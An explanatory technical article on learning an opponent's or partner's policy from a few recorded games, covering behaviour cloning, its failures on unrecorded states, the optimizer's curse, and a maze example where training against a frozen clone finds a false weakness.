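# Learning an Opponent's Policy from a Few Recorded Games: Behaviour Cloning, Its Failures on Unseen States, and Adversarial Co-Training

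## The problem of predicting an agent from a few recorded games

Opponent modelling means predicting how another agent will act from a record of its past actions, usually in order to choose one's own actions better. The other agent may be a program or a person, and either a rival or a teammate. In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) trace the word "opponent" to early work on competitive games such as chess, and many researchers now use it for partners too.

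Suppose a team in a simulated football tournament has ten recordings of the rival it will play next week. It also has the simulator, so it can play as many practice matches as it likes against anything except that rival. In all ten recordings, the rival attacks down the left. None of its ten opponents crowded the left, so nobody knows how it would respond to a team that did. The team must still choose how to play before next week's match.

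Wu, Tang and colleagues formalised this problem in *Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games* (NeurIPS 2023). They point to Go, football and online battle-arena games, where professionals study the past games of an opponent they cannot practise against. Their own experiments use only five recorded games in some environments, and ten or a hundred in another.

### Games, policies and equilibrium

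The formal model is a two-player Markov game, where each player is a side and one policy may control a whole football team. The game has a set of states, which in football describe the positions and motion of the ball and players, and a set of actions for each side, such as pass, shoot or run. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after both sides act. For example, a pass under pressure might arrive seven times in ten. Each side receives a reward at each step, say +1 for scoring and −1 for conceding. A reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step it lies in the future, so with γ = 0.99 a goal a hundred steps away is worth about 0.37 of a goal now. The game is zero-sum if one side's gain is the other's loss, and fully cooperative if both sides receive the same reward.

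A policy gives a probability to each action in every state: from this position, shoot with probability 0.2 and pass with probability 0.8. It needs an entry for every state, including those the agent has never been in. A trajectory is the record of one game, the states it passed through and the actions the players took there, so ten recordings are ten trajectories. The return is the discounted sum of one side's rewards over a game; a match whose only goal comes at step 100 returns about 0.37 to the scorer. For a side that plays policy $\pi$ against a side that plays $\pi_B$, the average return is

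$$J(\pi, \pi_B) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ the pair of actions that the two sides take in it.

Rock-paper-scissors, which has a single state and one move per player, can illustrate the remaining terms. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) considers a player who chooses rock 80% of the time and paper and scissors 10% each. A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given fixed policy. Against this player, the best response is always to play paper, which on average wins eight rounds in ten, draws one and loses one, earning 0.7 a round if a win counts +1 and a loss −1. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, both players pick each move with probability one third at equilibrium.

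Exploitability, or the Nash gap, is the most that any player could gain by deviating from the given policies. When an always-paper player faces the rock-heavy player, the paper player cannot improve, but the rock-heavy player loses 0.7 a round and could win 1 a round by switching to scissors. The exploitability of the pair is therefore 1.7. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses the larger of the two players' possible gains, while *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) uses their sum. Both measures are zero exactly at an equilibrium.

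In self-play, a program trains against a copy of itself, such as its latest version, or against an opponent that learns alongside it. It uses no data on any particular agent. In zero-sum games, the aim is to end up near equilibrium.

### What the learner has and what it lacks

The target agent is the real opponent or partner that the learner will meet later. It plays a fixed policy $\pi_B$, which may choose randomly among actions in a state but does not change between games. The learner cannot inspect $\pi_B$. It has a fixed set of trajectories in which the target agent played against other policies, and it cannot collect more. Wu and colleagues assume nothing about those other policies, which may be anything from random movement to equilibrium play, and they allow for recordings that end early or are partly masked. The learner also has the game itself and can simulate any number of matches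 between policies it has. The goal is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises $J(\pi, \pi_B)$, but the learner cannot compute this quantity without $\pi_B$.

The target agent's opponents in the recordings matter a good deal, because a trajectory contains only the states that both sides' choices led to. Ganzfried observes that in sequential games, a player never finds out what its opponent would have done at a point that play did not reach. For example, ten matches against timid teams give little evidence of how the target agent behaves under pressure.

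The assumption that the target agent stays fixed is strong. Albrecht and Stone list modelling agents whose behaviour changes as one of the field's open problems, and people in particular adapt. A team that spends the week studying its rival should expect the rival to be studying it too. The assumption is easier to defend for a program that its developers have frozen, or for a contest too short for anyone to adjust.

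If the learner had full access to the target agent's policy $\pi_B$, it could train against that policy in the simulator, and most of the difficulty would go away. Some research on exploiting opponents assumes this access. Wu and colleagues object that it lets the learner ask what the target agent would do in any situation. Imitation learning theorists make the same distinction. Viano and colleagues call a learner interactive if it can query the expert at any state it encounters, and non-interactive if it has only a dataset of the expert's own play.

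At the other extreme, the learner knows nothing about its opponent. It trains against a population of invented opponents in case the real one resembles some of them, so the result depends heavily on how varied the population is. A compromise is to train a policy that can adjust quickly. *L2E* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains a base policy against automatically generated opponents until it can adapt to a new opponent in a few games. Those games are live, though, and the football team gets no live games against its opponent before the match.

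Offline reinforcement learning also removes access to the simulator. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error on reward, but in the offline version the learner has only logged data. It is therefore as uncertain about how the game would respond off the recorded path as about what the other player would do. One response is to learn a substitute simulator. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such method, offline equilibrium finding, which trains a model of the game's dynamics on the dataset and runs that instead. It is hard to rely strictly on logged data, and the method's inventors used a true simulator at test time to choose how far to mix in a cloned policy.

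A simulator lets the football team be cautious without staying close to the recorded games. Wu and colleagues point out that without one, the problem reduces to ordinary offline reinforcement learning or imitation, since the target agent's behaviour might as well be part of the environment. With a simulator, the only unknown is what the target agent would do. The learner can therefore deliberately enter unrecorded states, provided that it does well in them however the target agent behaves. Methods that keep the learner close to the data rule out this option.

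### BC-First

The obvious plan is to build a model of the target agent and train against it. Wu and colleagues call this BC-First. The learner starts with behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to fit a policy $\mu$ that gives high probability to the recorded actions in the recorded states. It then freezes this opponent model, puts it in the simulator in place of the target agent, and trains a response policy $\pi$ by reinforcement learning to maximise $J(\pi, \mu)$.

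Freezing the model makes the second step a familiar one. If the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$, the chance of arriving in state $s'$ is now

$$P_\mu(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{b} \mu(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

where $b$ runs over the actions open to the model. These are the game's own transition probabilities, averaged over what the model would do, and the rewards average in the same way. What remains is a Markov decision process, a problem with a single decision-maker, and standard reinforcement learning algorithms apply to it directly.

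Recorded games are useful even though self-play needs none, because they can show how a particular opponent or partner plays. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees an average return of at least a fixed level, called the value of the game, against any opponent. But it may not exploit a weak one. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy averages zero even against a player who throws rock four times in five and splits the other throws evenly, while always playing paper would average 0.7 a round. Researchers on chess programs encountered this limitation decades ago. According to Albrecht and Stone, the dominant approach was minimax, which assumes an opponent who makes no mistakes, and researchers came to see that a program could do better by exploiting real players' limitations. The argument for predicting a partner is different and perhaps stronger. Driving on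 the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, so a driver who computes one of them still doesn't know which one the oncoming driver has chosen.

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player models the other by the observed frequencies of its past actions and responds to that model. Albrecht and Stone treat it as the archetype of what they call policy reconstruction. One drawback they list is that such methods may need many observations to produce a useful model.

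An early example of behaviour cloning comes from driving. In 1988 Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University that steered a converted van using a camera image and a laser range finder. The network was trained on 1,200 artificial road images, not on a person's driving. Pomerleau hoped to train it on human driving next, but warned that examples of good driving would not be enough, because the network also needed examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake. Three years later, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he reported training the network on human driving. After about five minutes of training while a person drove, it could steer at up to 20 miles per hour. The person had kept to the middle of the road, so Pomerleau created the missing examples of recovery by using software to shift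 each camera image sideways, making 14 more, and correcting the steering direction for each shift.

That trick has no obvious counterpart in games. We can use geometry to calculate how to steer a displaced van back to the centre, but we have no comparable way to work out what a particular rival would do in a position it has never been in.

### Three failures

Relying on a clone of an agent can go wrong in several ways, and it helps to track which agent loses to which.

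In one case the football team wins nearly all its practice matches against the clone and then loses the real match. The cause is out-of-distribution states, which the recorded games never or almost never reached. The data do not constrain the clone there, and Wu and colleagues note that it can differ arbitrarily from the target agent. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns the most reward against the clone, and an opponent that acts senselessly in unfamiliar states is easy to exploit. Training therefore tends to pull the response policy towards states where the clone is wrong, which may do more damage than reaching them at random would. The problem may never arise when the recordings show the target agent in diverse situations, and Wu and colleagues accept that BC-First can then be enough. Their alternative for more limited data, Constrained Self-Play, keeps training the opponent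 model as an adversary instead of freezing it.

A clone of a strong player fails in a different way when it plays games itself, because an adversary can lead it into states that the recordings don't cover. The simplest form of cloning, which counts the actions taken in each state, plays uniformly at random in those states. More recordings may not help. Freihaut and colleagues prove that for any method that learns from recordings alone, there is a game in which the exploitability of the learned policies stays constant even with infinite data. This holds even though the recorded players were in equilibrium, and even if the learner knows the transition probabilities exactly. The recorded players have no reason to visit certain states, so no number of their games shows how to play there. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) reports a similar result for an imitator that matches its experts' statistics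 without error. Its exploitability has a useful bound only if play covers every state and the match includes actions as well as states. However, Viano and colleagues report that a method that queries the expert clearly outperforms cloning in Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4.

The remaining danger is that other players can exploit the response policy. Always playing paper is the best response to the rock-heavy player, but it loses every round to anyone who plays scissors. Albrecht and Stone raise this risk for a policy optimised against an inaccurate model. In this example the model is perfect, yet the policy can still be exploited by strangers and by a target agent that changes its habits. Better data would make the football team's practice results hold up on match day, but it would not protect the always-paper policy from scissors. The usual protection is to keep the response policy near equilibrium,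 which gives up part of the gain and does not correct errors in the opponent model.

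## Fitting the opponent model and seeing what the data leave out

In the cloning step of BC-First, the learner fits the opponent model $\mu$ by minimising the average negative log-probability of the target agent's recorded actions:

$$L(\mu) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t} \log \mu(b_t^i \mid s_t^i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of games, $N$ is the total number of decisions in them, and $s_t^i$ and $b_t^i$ are the state and the target agent's action at step $t$ of game $i$. If the model gives three recorded actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, their terms are 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is 1.07. The less probability the model gives a recorded action, the larger that action's term, and a probability of zero would make the loss infinite.

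Minimising this loss is the same as maximum likelihood estimation. The probability of a game is the product of the game's transition probabilities, the other side's action probabilities and the target agent's action probabilities. Only the last of these depend on $\mu$, so the model that minimises the loss also makes the recorded games most likely. If the model has a separate entry for every state, the solution is the recorded frequencies, so eight passes and two shots from a position give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

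The sum contains no term for a state that never occurs in the recordings, so every possible behaviour there gives the same loss. The model's behaviour in such a state depends on how the programmer initialised it or, for a neural network, on how the network happens to extrapolate from other states.

### Fitting in practice

The model's inputs should match what the target agent could see when it acted. In a turn-based game, this is the position on the target agent's turn, not the one the learner faces a move earlier. *BRExIt* (Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers, 2022), a method for training game-playing programs with opponent models, stores each opponent's own view of the game for this reason. Poker is harder because a player who folds does not show its cards, so the learner never finds out which state that player was in. Ganzfried sums the likelihood over every hand consistent with what the learner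 saw.

To check the fit, the learner should hold back whole games as test data. The ball and players barely move between consecutive steps of a football recording. If the learner split the data at random by state, nearly every test state would have a near-copy in the training set, and a model that had memorised the games would look accurate. With ten recordings, the learner can train on eight and test on two, then rotate until each game has been used for testing.

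A game with 3,000 steps provides less information than 3,000 independent examples, because the steps depend on one another. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) makes a related theoretical point. For the simplest version of cloning, which counts mismatched actions, this dependence means that the standard error bound improves with the number of recordings but not with their length.

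A large network can memorise ten games. Its training loss keeps falling as the probability it assigns to each recorded action approaches 1, while its loss on the held-out games falls for a time and then rises. Early stopping keeps the version with the lowest held-out loss. A single visit to a state is weak evidence of the agent's policy there, since the recorded action could be one the agent takes only 5% of the time.

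The learner should also keep the model stochastic. If it replaces the probabilities with the single most likely action, the rival that passed eight times and shot twice will always pass in the model. A response policy trained against that model never has to defend a shot from that position. Scoring the model by its number of mismatched actions encourages the same error, because always passing minimises that number.

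### What ten games leave out

Suppose that play reaches a certain state in 5% of the target agent's games and that the games are independent. The chance that ten recordings all miss it is $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. With a hundred recordings, it falls to about 0.006. The table gives the same calculation for other states.

| Share of games that reach the state | Chance that 10 games miss it | Chance that 100 games miss it |
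|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.11 | almost 0 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 |

A real game has many uncommon states. If 200 of them each arise in 5% of games, ten recordings will on average miss about 120. About 63 will appear in exactly one recording, and about 17 in two or more.

Even when a state appears, a handful of visits reveals little about what the agent does there. If the agent took some action with probability $p$, the chance of ten visits without it would be $(1-p)^{10}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 0.26. Ten visits without a shot therefore establish with 95% confidence only that the agent shoots from there less than 26% of the time. A hundred recordings would almost certainly include the state that arises in 5% of games, but they would contain only about five visits to it, which raises the limit to 45% if none includes a shot.

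The last row of the table is different, because more recordings of the same kind cannot help. If the game unfolds as a tree, so that only one sequence of moves leads to each state, the probability of reaching $s$ is

$$d(s) = c(s)\, x_B(s)\, x_O(s)$$

where $c(s)$ is the contribution of chance, $x_B(s)$ is the product of the target agent's action probabilities along the way, and $x_O(s)$ is the same product for whoever it was playing. If none of the recorded opponents ever makes one of the necessary moves, $x_O(s)$ is zero and so is $d(s)$.

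Suppose 5% of the football rival's past opponents crowded the left, and half of those matches led to a particular position near the corner flag. That position arises in 2.5% of the rival's past matches, so ten recordings will miss it about 78% of the time. A response policy that crowds the left in every match would reach it in half of its games, twenty times as often. Theorists call the largest such ratio across all positions the concentrability coefficient. If no past opponent crowded the left, the ratio is infinite.

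Low loss on the held-out games does not protect against this, since those games come from the same matches against the same opponents. Suppose two models agree in every recorded state but differ when a team crowds the left, which never happens in the recordings. One keeps running into the crowd and the other switches to the right, yet their held-out losses are identical. If they also match the rival in the recorded states, both are dataset-consistent policies, meaning policies that match the target agent on those states whatever they do elsewhere. Hernandez and colleagues warn that a learned opponent model may be usable only on states from the distribution it was trained on.

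### A learner that collected too narrow a dataset

Coverage can be poor even when the learner can play the real opponents. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) study a game in which players meet in pairs and one of them, the donor, can give up some of its own payoff to provide the other with a larger benefit. The recipient then rates the donor, and the ratings form a reputation that later partners can see. In one experiment, the learner faced two fixed opponents that followed Stern Judging, a strict norm under which the donor's rating depends partly on the recipient's reputation. A good response is to give to players with high reputations and refuse those with low ones.

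The learner fitted neural networks to the opponents' visible donations and ratings, froze the networks, trained its own policy against them, then played more real games and repeated the cycle. The data came from the learner's own play, which was mostly in situations where everyone cooperates, so the networks had few examples from anywhere else. Only one training run in three found the conditional rule, compared with five out of five when the learner could use the opponents' true policies.

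To fix this, Lin and colleagues had the learner play 100 games at random before any training, fitted the networks to those games and then froze them. Seven of the ten runs found the rule, and those seven earned 94% of the payoff available with the true policies. This suggests that wider data helped, but the researchers also made the learner's actions noisier, trained for longer and lowered the learning rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the data. The average payoff over all ten runs was 2.81 per interaction. A version whose only change was a little noise earned 2.71, although none of its three runs found the rule.

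A second experiment varied only the players' starting reputations. Here the learner chose which ratings to give, and again used fitted networks in place of its opponents. It earned 0.43 per interaction when every player started at 0.5, and 0.82 when the starting values were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each condition had only five runs, and the payoffs in the second varied a lot. Still, a varied start gives the networks examples that the learner's own play might never produce. The football team has only recordings of its rival, so it can do neither of these things.

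Lin and colleagues wrote the opponents' rules themselves, so they could test the frozen networks across the whole range of inputs, which is impossible with a real rival. The largest error was 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the learner's payoff against the networks stayed about 1.0 per interaction higher than against the opponents themselves. The gap existed before any policy training, so the learner didn't create it by searching for weaknesses in the model. The researchers suspect that tiny errors in the same direction add up over the roughly 50 interactions in a game, because later reputations depend on earlier ones. If so, a model can be accurate at every step and still mispredict the outcome of a game.

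### When the clone's own mistakes cause the drift

Much of the theory of behaviour cloning concerns a single agent in a fixed environment, where a clone also ends up in unfamiliar states, but without another agent leading it there. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) point out that a cloned policy, unlike an ordinary classifier, affects its own later inputs, a problem Pomerleau addressed by shifting his camera images. They show that the clone's errors compound, and that the resulting bound on lost performance grows with the square of the task's length.

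Some arithmetic shows where the square comes from. Suppose a clone errs on average once in a thousand steps while it is in familiar states. If it recovers immediately from each error, it makes an average of 0.1 errors over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200. If it never recovers, and so errs at every step after its first mistake, the averages are about 4.9 and 19. Doubling the length of the task therefore doubles the average number of errors when the clone recovers and nearly quadruples it when the clone doesn't.

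Ross and Bagnell's solution was to train over several rounds of interaction, moving gradually from the expert's policy to the learned one. They tested it on a kart-racing game and Mario Bros. The method requires an expert who is available during training, but here the expert is the target agent, which is unavailable.

Foster and colleagues argue that quadratic growth is not inherent in cloning. They consider an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, and a learner that minimises the log loss over a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the expert's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the clone's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by no more than

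$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the most total reward that one game can give and $n$ is the number of recordings. The length of the game does not appear. If the agent can earn up to 1 at every step, $R$ grows with the length and so does the bound, but only in proportion.

The proof uses the fact that the clone and the expert are in the same states until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree during a game is therefore the same whichever of them is playing, so data from the expert's own games are enough to estimate it. The clone can lose at most $R$ from a disagreement. If the chance of any disagreement is 5% and $R$ is 1, the clone loses at most 0.05 on average, however long the game.

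Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari shooting game, using recordings of experts trained by reinforcement learning. They scaled rewards so that longer games were not worth more, and the clone's shortfall did not grow with the length of the game. Quadratic growth returns if the policy has separate parameters for every step. It can also return when the expert randomises, as many game players do. If the agent can then earn reward at every step, the number of recordings needed grows in the worst case with the square of the game's length.

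For ten recorded games, the guarantee is vacuous. With $R = 1$, only a thousand candidate policies and 95% confidence, the bound is about 8.5, although the shortfall cannot exceed 1. The bound drops to 0.1 only at around 850 games. Actual clones may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

A more basic limit is that the theorem compares the clone with the expert in the same environment, and in a game the other player is part of the environment. Given enough recordings, a clone of the football rival should do about as well as the rival against the kinds of team in those recordings, but the theorem doesn't cover play against a team that crowds the left. In the single-agent case, better cloning makes the drift rarer because the clone's own mistakes cause it. In a game, the other player can steer play into an unrecorded state even if the clone is perfect in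 every recorded one.

This may also explain why querying the expert helped in Viano and colleagues' board games. Foster and colleagues prove that querying cannot improve on cloning in general without further assumptions about the set of policies. But in a two-player game, the learner can query positions that the experts would never reach against each other.

### What can fill the gaps

Any prediction about an unseen state requires an assumption from outside the data. The simplest is a prior, a probability distribution over the agent's possible strategies before the learner sees any data. For games without hidden information, Ganzfried describes using a Dirichlet prior, which amounts to adding a few imaginary observations of each action at each decision point. If there are three actions and the learner adds one imaginary observation of each, then after ten real observations of the first action,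 its estimated probability is 11/13 and the other two are at 1/13 each. At a decision point that play never reached, all three stay at 1/3.

This prior treats each decision separately, so evidence that a rival is timid in midfield does not change the model's predictions near goal. A prior over whole strategies can link the two. In Bayesian Best Response, the learner draws a small number of complete strategies from the prior, uses Bayes' rule to weight them by how well they explain the recorded actions, and responds to the weighted mixture. Behaviour in the recorded states then affects predictions in all other states, but the model can only be a blend of the strategies drawn.

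Ganzfried shows with rock-paper-scissors how this can fail. The opponent picks each move one third of the time. The learner has drawn three strategies, with probabilities for rock, paper and scissors of (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). An equal blend of the three would match the opponent exactly, but Bayes' rule compares how well each strategy explains the data on its own. The first does so slightly better than the third and much better than the second. After 300 typical rounds, the first has over 99% of the weight, and more data only increases its share. The learner therefore predicts that scissors will earn 0.2 a round, although every move earns zero on average.

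Ganzfried's proposed replacement does approach the opponent's true strategy, provided that the observations are informative enough, so the coverage problem remains. He acknowledges that Bayesian Best Response has done much better than equilibrium play in experiments against weak opponents. With ten recordings, I expect what the prior implies about unseen states to matter more than what happens after infinitely many rounds.

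Games by other players are another source of evidence. A learner can pre-train one model on many players and then adapt it to the target agent, assuming that players who behave alike in the recorded states also behave alike elsewhere. This could help the football team, since some other team has surely faced a crowded left. Lin and colleagues tried a simple version, in which a single network models all the opponents and a short list of numbers identifies each one. In populations of 5 to 30 players, the learner's payoff against Stern Judging opponents stayed at 93–95% of the benchmark. The test was easy, though, because those opponents all followed the same rule.

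*L2E* trains a base policy to adapt to a new opponent in one or a few gradient updates, without an explicit opponent model. Wu and colleagues generate training opponents by searching first for policies that the learner cannot exploit even after adapting, and then for policies whose games differ as much as possible from one another. In two poker games and a small grid version of football, the base policy adapted to unfamiliar opponents faster than the alternatives did. Any assumption about unseen states is implicit in the choice of training opponents.

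In-context opponent models, such as TAO and OMIS, adapt to a new opponent without changing the network's parameters. The developer trains a transformer on games against many opponents. The transformer then takes the new opponent's games as part of its input and uses them to choose its actions. This may suit a small set of recordings better than repeated gradient updates, but it still relies on the new opponent resembling those in training.

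If there are no other players to learn from, the learner can generate some. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models for Game-Theoretic Opponent Modeling* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) starts each player with a single policy, which may be random. It then repeatedly trains a new policy to respond to the current mixture of opponents, adds it to the collection and recomputes the mixture. During a real game, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that it is facing each of these policies. In an unseen state, it predicts that the opponent will do what the most likely policies would do there. This assumes that real players resemble the generated policies.

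Li and colleagues tested their agents with people in Deal or No Deal, a bargaining game. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pool of books, hats and basketballs, and neither knows how much the other values each item. The best agents' deals with people were about as good for the two sides combined as deals between people. That is encouraging for a method that needs no human recordings, but the agents also searched ahead during play, so we cannot tell from this result alone how well they predicted their partners.

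Hernandez and colleagues' method is more cautious. Their program plans by simulating possible continuations, and it uses the opponent model only to decide which replies to examine first. As the simulations accumulate, their results override the model's predictions, and with unlimited computation the program would plan for an opponent who plays perfectly. A wrong prediction about an unseen state therefore does less harm. In Connect4, the method produced stronger policies than the same algorithm without opponent models, for equal computing time. But the program could play its opponents throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with a model fitted to ten recordings.

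## How training against the model finds weaknesses that do not exist

Reinforcement learning pulls the response policy towards the clone's mistakes a little at a time.

In the football team's practice matches, the response policy starts out acting almost at random, so in a few matches its players happen to crowd the left. No recording shows how the rival handles crowding, and the clone keeps running into the crowd and losing the ball. Those matches bring more reward than average, so the algorithm raises the probability of the actions taken in them. The next batch contains more crowding, which gives the algorithm more chances to refine it. After enough batches, the response policy crowds the left in every match. The frozen clone never adjusts, although the real rival might switch to the right.

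The clone can also err in the other direction, for example by defending corner kicks better than the rival does. Corners then lead to few goals in training, so the policy learns to use them less and the team misses a real weakness. Even if the clone's errors cancel out over all states, they will not cancel in the states that the trained policy visits, because training favours states where the clone is too easy to beat. When the clone stands in for a partner, training favours states where it is too helpful. A policy trained with a clone of a human cook in the kitchen game Overcooked might wait for a plate that the person never brings.

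In the compounding error that Ross and Bagnell analysed, the clone's own mistakes lead it into states missing from the recorded games, whereas in BC-First the response policy steers play into such states. Suppose the clone plays absurdly in a position that arises in about 1% of matches against ordinary opponents. A response policy that learns to reach this position can do so in nearly every match, and longer training gives it more time to find the position.

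### The best of twenty plans

A plan's average result against the clone is its true value plus an error:

$$J(\pi, \mu) = J(\pi, \pi_B) + e(\pi)$$

Training searches for the plan with the highest estimated value, which may reflect a high true value, a large positive error or both. Suppose the team compares 20 plans that would all do equally well against the rival, and that the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the 20 errors averages 1.87, so the plan that looks best will fall short of its estimate by that much on average. The average shortfall is 0.85 with three plans, 1.54 with ten and about 3.2 with a thousand.

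The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that it does not depend on the normal distribution. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best plan, and its true value is no higher, so its error is at least as large. The truly best plan's error averages zero because its estimate played no part in identifying it as best. The chosen plan's average error therefore cannot be negative.

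The shortfall is largest when all the plans are equally good. It shrinks if one plan is far better than the rest, because that plan will usually have the highest estimate too. It also shrinks if the errors are positively correlated, as they will be for plans that pass through the same positions. For example, if the clone's goalkeeper is poor, every plan to shoot looks better by a similar amount, so the ranking among those plans barely changes.

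The example also understates the problem, because a clone's errors tend to be larger in unrecorded states. Suppose the 20 plans are still equally good, but ten stay close to recorded play and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the other ten enter unrecorded states and have errors with a standard deviation of 1. More than 99% of the time, the plan that looks best will be one of the ten that enter unrecorded states.

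Reinforcement learning can suffer from the optimizer's curse even when the model is perfect. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example in which one move ends the game with a reward of 0, and another leads to a state with many actions whose rewards average −0.1 but vary widely. After a few tries of each action, one will probably seem to have a high reward, so the algorithm may prefer the second move even though it is worse on average. More games fix this, because the average for each action approaches its true value. The football team can remove this noise by playing more practice matches, but those matches only measure the clone's behaviour more precisely and do not make it more like the rival's.

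Testing the plan against a second clone may not reveal the error either. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no policy could raise expected employment above that of random placement. They then applied a published method that fits a model to past placements, uses it to choose assignments and uses predictions again to estimate the gain. The estimated gain was about 60%, but the true gain was zero. Published studies of refugee placement had reported gains of 22–75%.

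Bastani and colleagues also prove that such false gains can be large even when the model is accurate on held-out data and the gains are measured with a separate model fitted to different data. One reason is regularisation, which stops a model from fitting noise by pulling its predictions towards a default. The pull is strongest where data are scarce, and it can bias both models in the same direction. The football team could fit one clone to five recordings and a second clone to the other five, but if none of the recordings shows the left side crowded, both clones may run into that side when it is.

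An evaluation can avoid the model by reweighting past outcomes to resemble what the new policy would have produced. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) builds this check into training by favouring policies whose advantage is likely to be statistically significant in the reweighted data. But reweighting needs past examples of the new policy's choices, and the football team has none if no past opponent crowded the left.

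### A false weakness in a maze

Wu and colleagues built a small maze game in which the failure is easy to follow. Player 1 is the target agent, and the learner controls player 2. Player 1 has corridors to exits with rewards of 4 and 64, and player 2 has corridors to exits with rewards of 1, 16 and 256. Both players can see the whole maze. The first to reach an exit receives its reward, the other player loses the same amount, and the game ends. Player 1 wins ties, and both players lose 500 if nobody reaches an exit within ten steps.

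Player 1's policy is to head for 64 when player 2 heads for 256, head for 4 when player 2 heads for 16, and stay put otherwise.

In the recorded games, player 2 always sets off for 256. Player 1 sets off for 64, gets there first and wins 64. Every recording shows the same race, so a thousand of them would contain no more information than one. The clone learns to head for 64 whatever player 2 does, because the recordings never show player 2 going anywhere else and so contain no evidence that player 1's choice depends on player 2's.

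Player 2 trains against this clone. If player 2 heads for 256, it loses 64, as in the recordings. If it heads for 1, it gets there first and earns 1. If it heads for 16, the clone carries on towards 64, so player 2 gets there first and earns 16. Training therefore settles on 16.

In the real game, player 2 sets off for 16, and player 1 responds by heading for 4. Player 1 arrives first and player 2 loses 4. Training had found that the clone ignores a rival who is heading for 16, but the real player 1 does not have this weakness.

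| Player 2 heads for | The clone heads for | Player 2's result against the clone | The real player 1 | Player 2's result against the real player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | +1 | stays put | +1 |
| 16 | 64 | +16 | heads for 4 | −4 |
| 256 | 64 | −64 | heads for 64 | −64 |

The best plan against the real player is to head for 1. A developer who compared the plans by their training results would choose the wrong one, because 16 looks much better. Held-out recordings would not help, since the clone predicts them perfectly.

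Wu and colleagues designed the maze to produce this failure, so it shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. They also report that performance fell between training and testing in simulated football. A clone's guess can also be right. In their second maze case, player 1 does head for 64 every time, and going for 16 is the best plan.

### Where the gap comes from

Wu and colleagues derive a formula for the difference between a response policy's real value and its value against the model. Let $V^{\pi,\pi_B}(s)$ be the average return that the response policy will collect from state $s$ onwards against the target agent, and $V^{\pi,\mu}(s)$ the same quantity against the opponent model. The gap is

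$$\varepsilon(s) = V^{\pi,\pi_B}(s) - V^{\pi,\mu}(s)$$

A negative gap means that the real game goes worse than practice. With $a$ for the learner's action and $b$ for the other player's, the gap satisfies

$$\begin{aligned}\varepsilon(s) = {}& \sum_{a,b,s'} \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,b)\,\big(\pi_B(b \mid s)-\mu(b \mid s)\big)\,\big(r(s,a,b,s')+\gamma V^{\pi,\mu}(s')\big) \\ &+ \gamma \sum_{a,b,s'} \pi(a \mid s)\,\pi_B(b \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,b)\,\varepsilon(s')\end{aligned}$$

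The first sum measures how much the model's error in the current state changes the learner's expected return. The factor $\pi_B(b \mid s)-\mu(b \mid s)$ is the difference between the target agent's and the model's probabilities of taking action $b$. The last factor is the learner's reward for this step if the other player takes $b$, plus the discounted value of continuing from the next state against the model. The factors $\pi(a \mid s)$ and $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$ average over the learner's actions and the possible next states.

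Suppose that when the football team crowds the left, the rival can either run into the crowd, which is worth 0.8 to the team, or switch to the right, which is worth −0.5. The clone runs into the crowd 90% of the time and the rival only 20%. The first sum is then

$$(0.2-0.9)\times 0.8 + (0.8-0.1)\times(-0.5) = -0.91$$

The team expects 0.67 from this state and will actually get −0.24, if the clone is right about everything that follows.

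The second sum adds any later gaps. It is the average gap in the next state, discounted by one step and weighted by $\pi_B$, so it covers the states that the real game would reach. If we apply the formula repeatedly to the states that follow, the total gap becomes a discounted sum of first terms along the path of the real game, so an error in a state that the real game never reaches contributes nothing.

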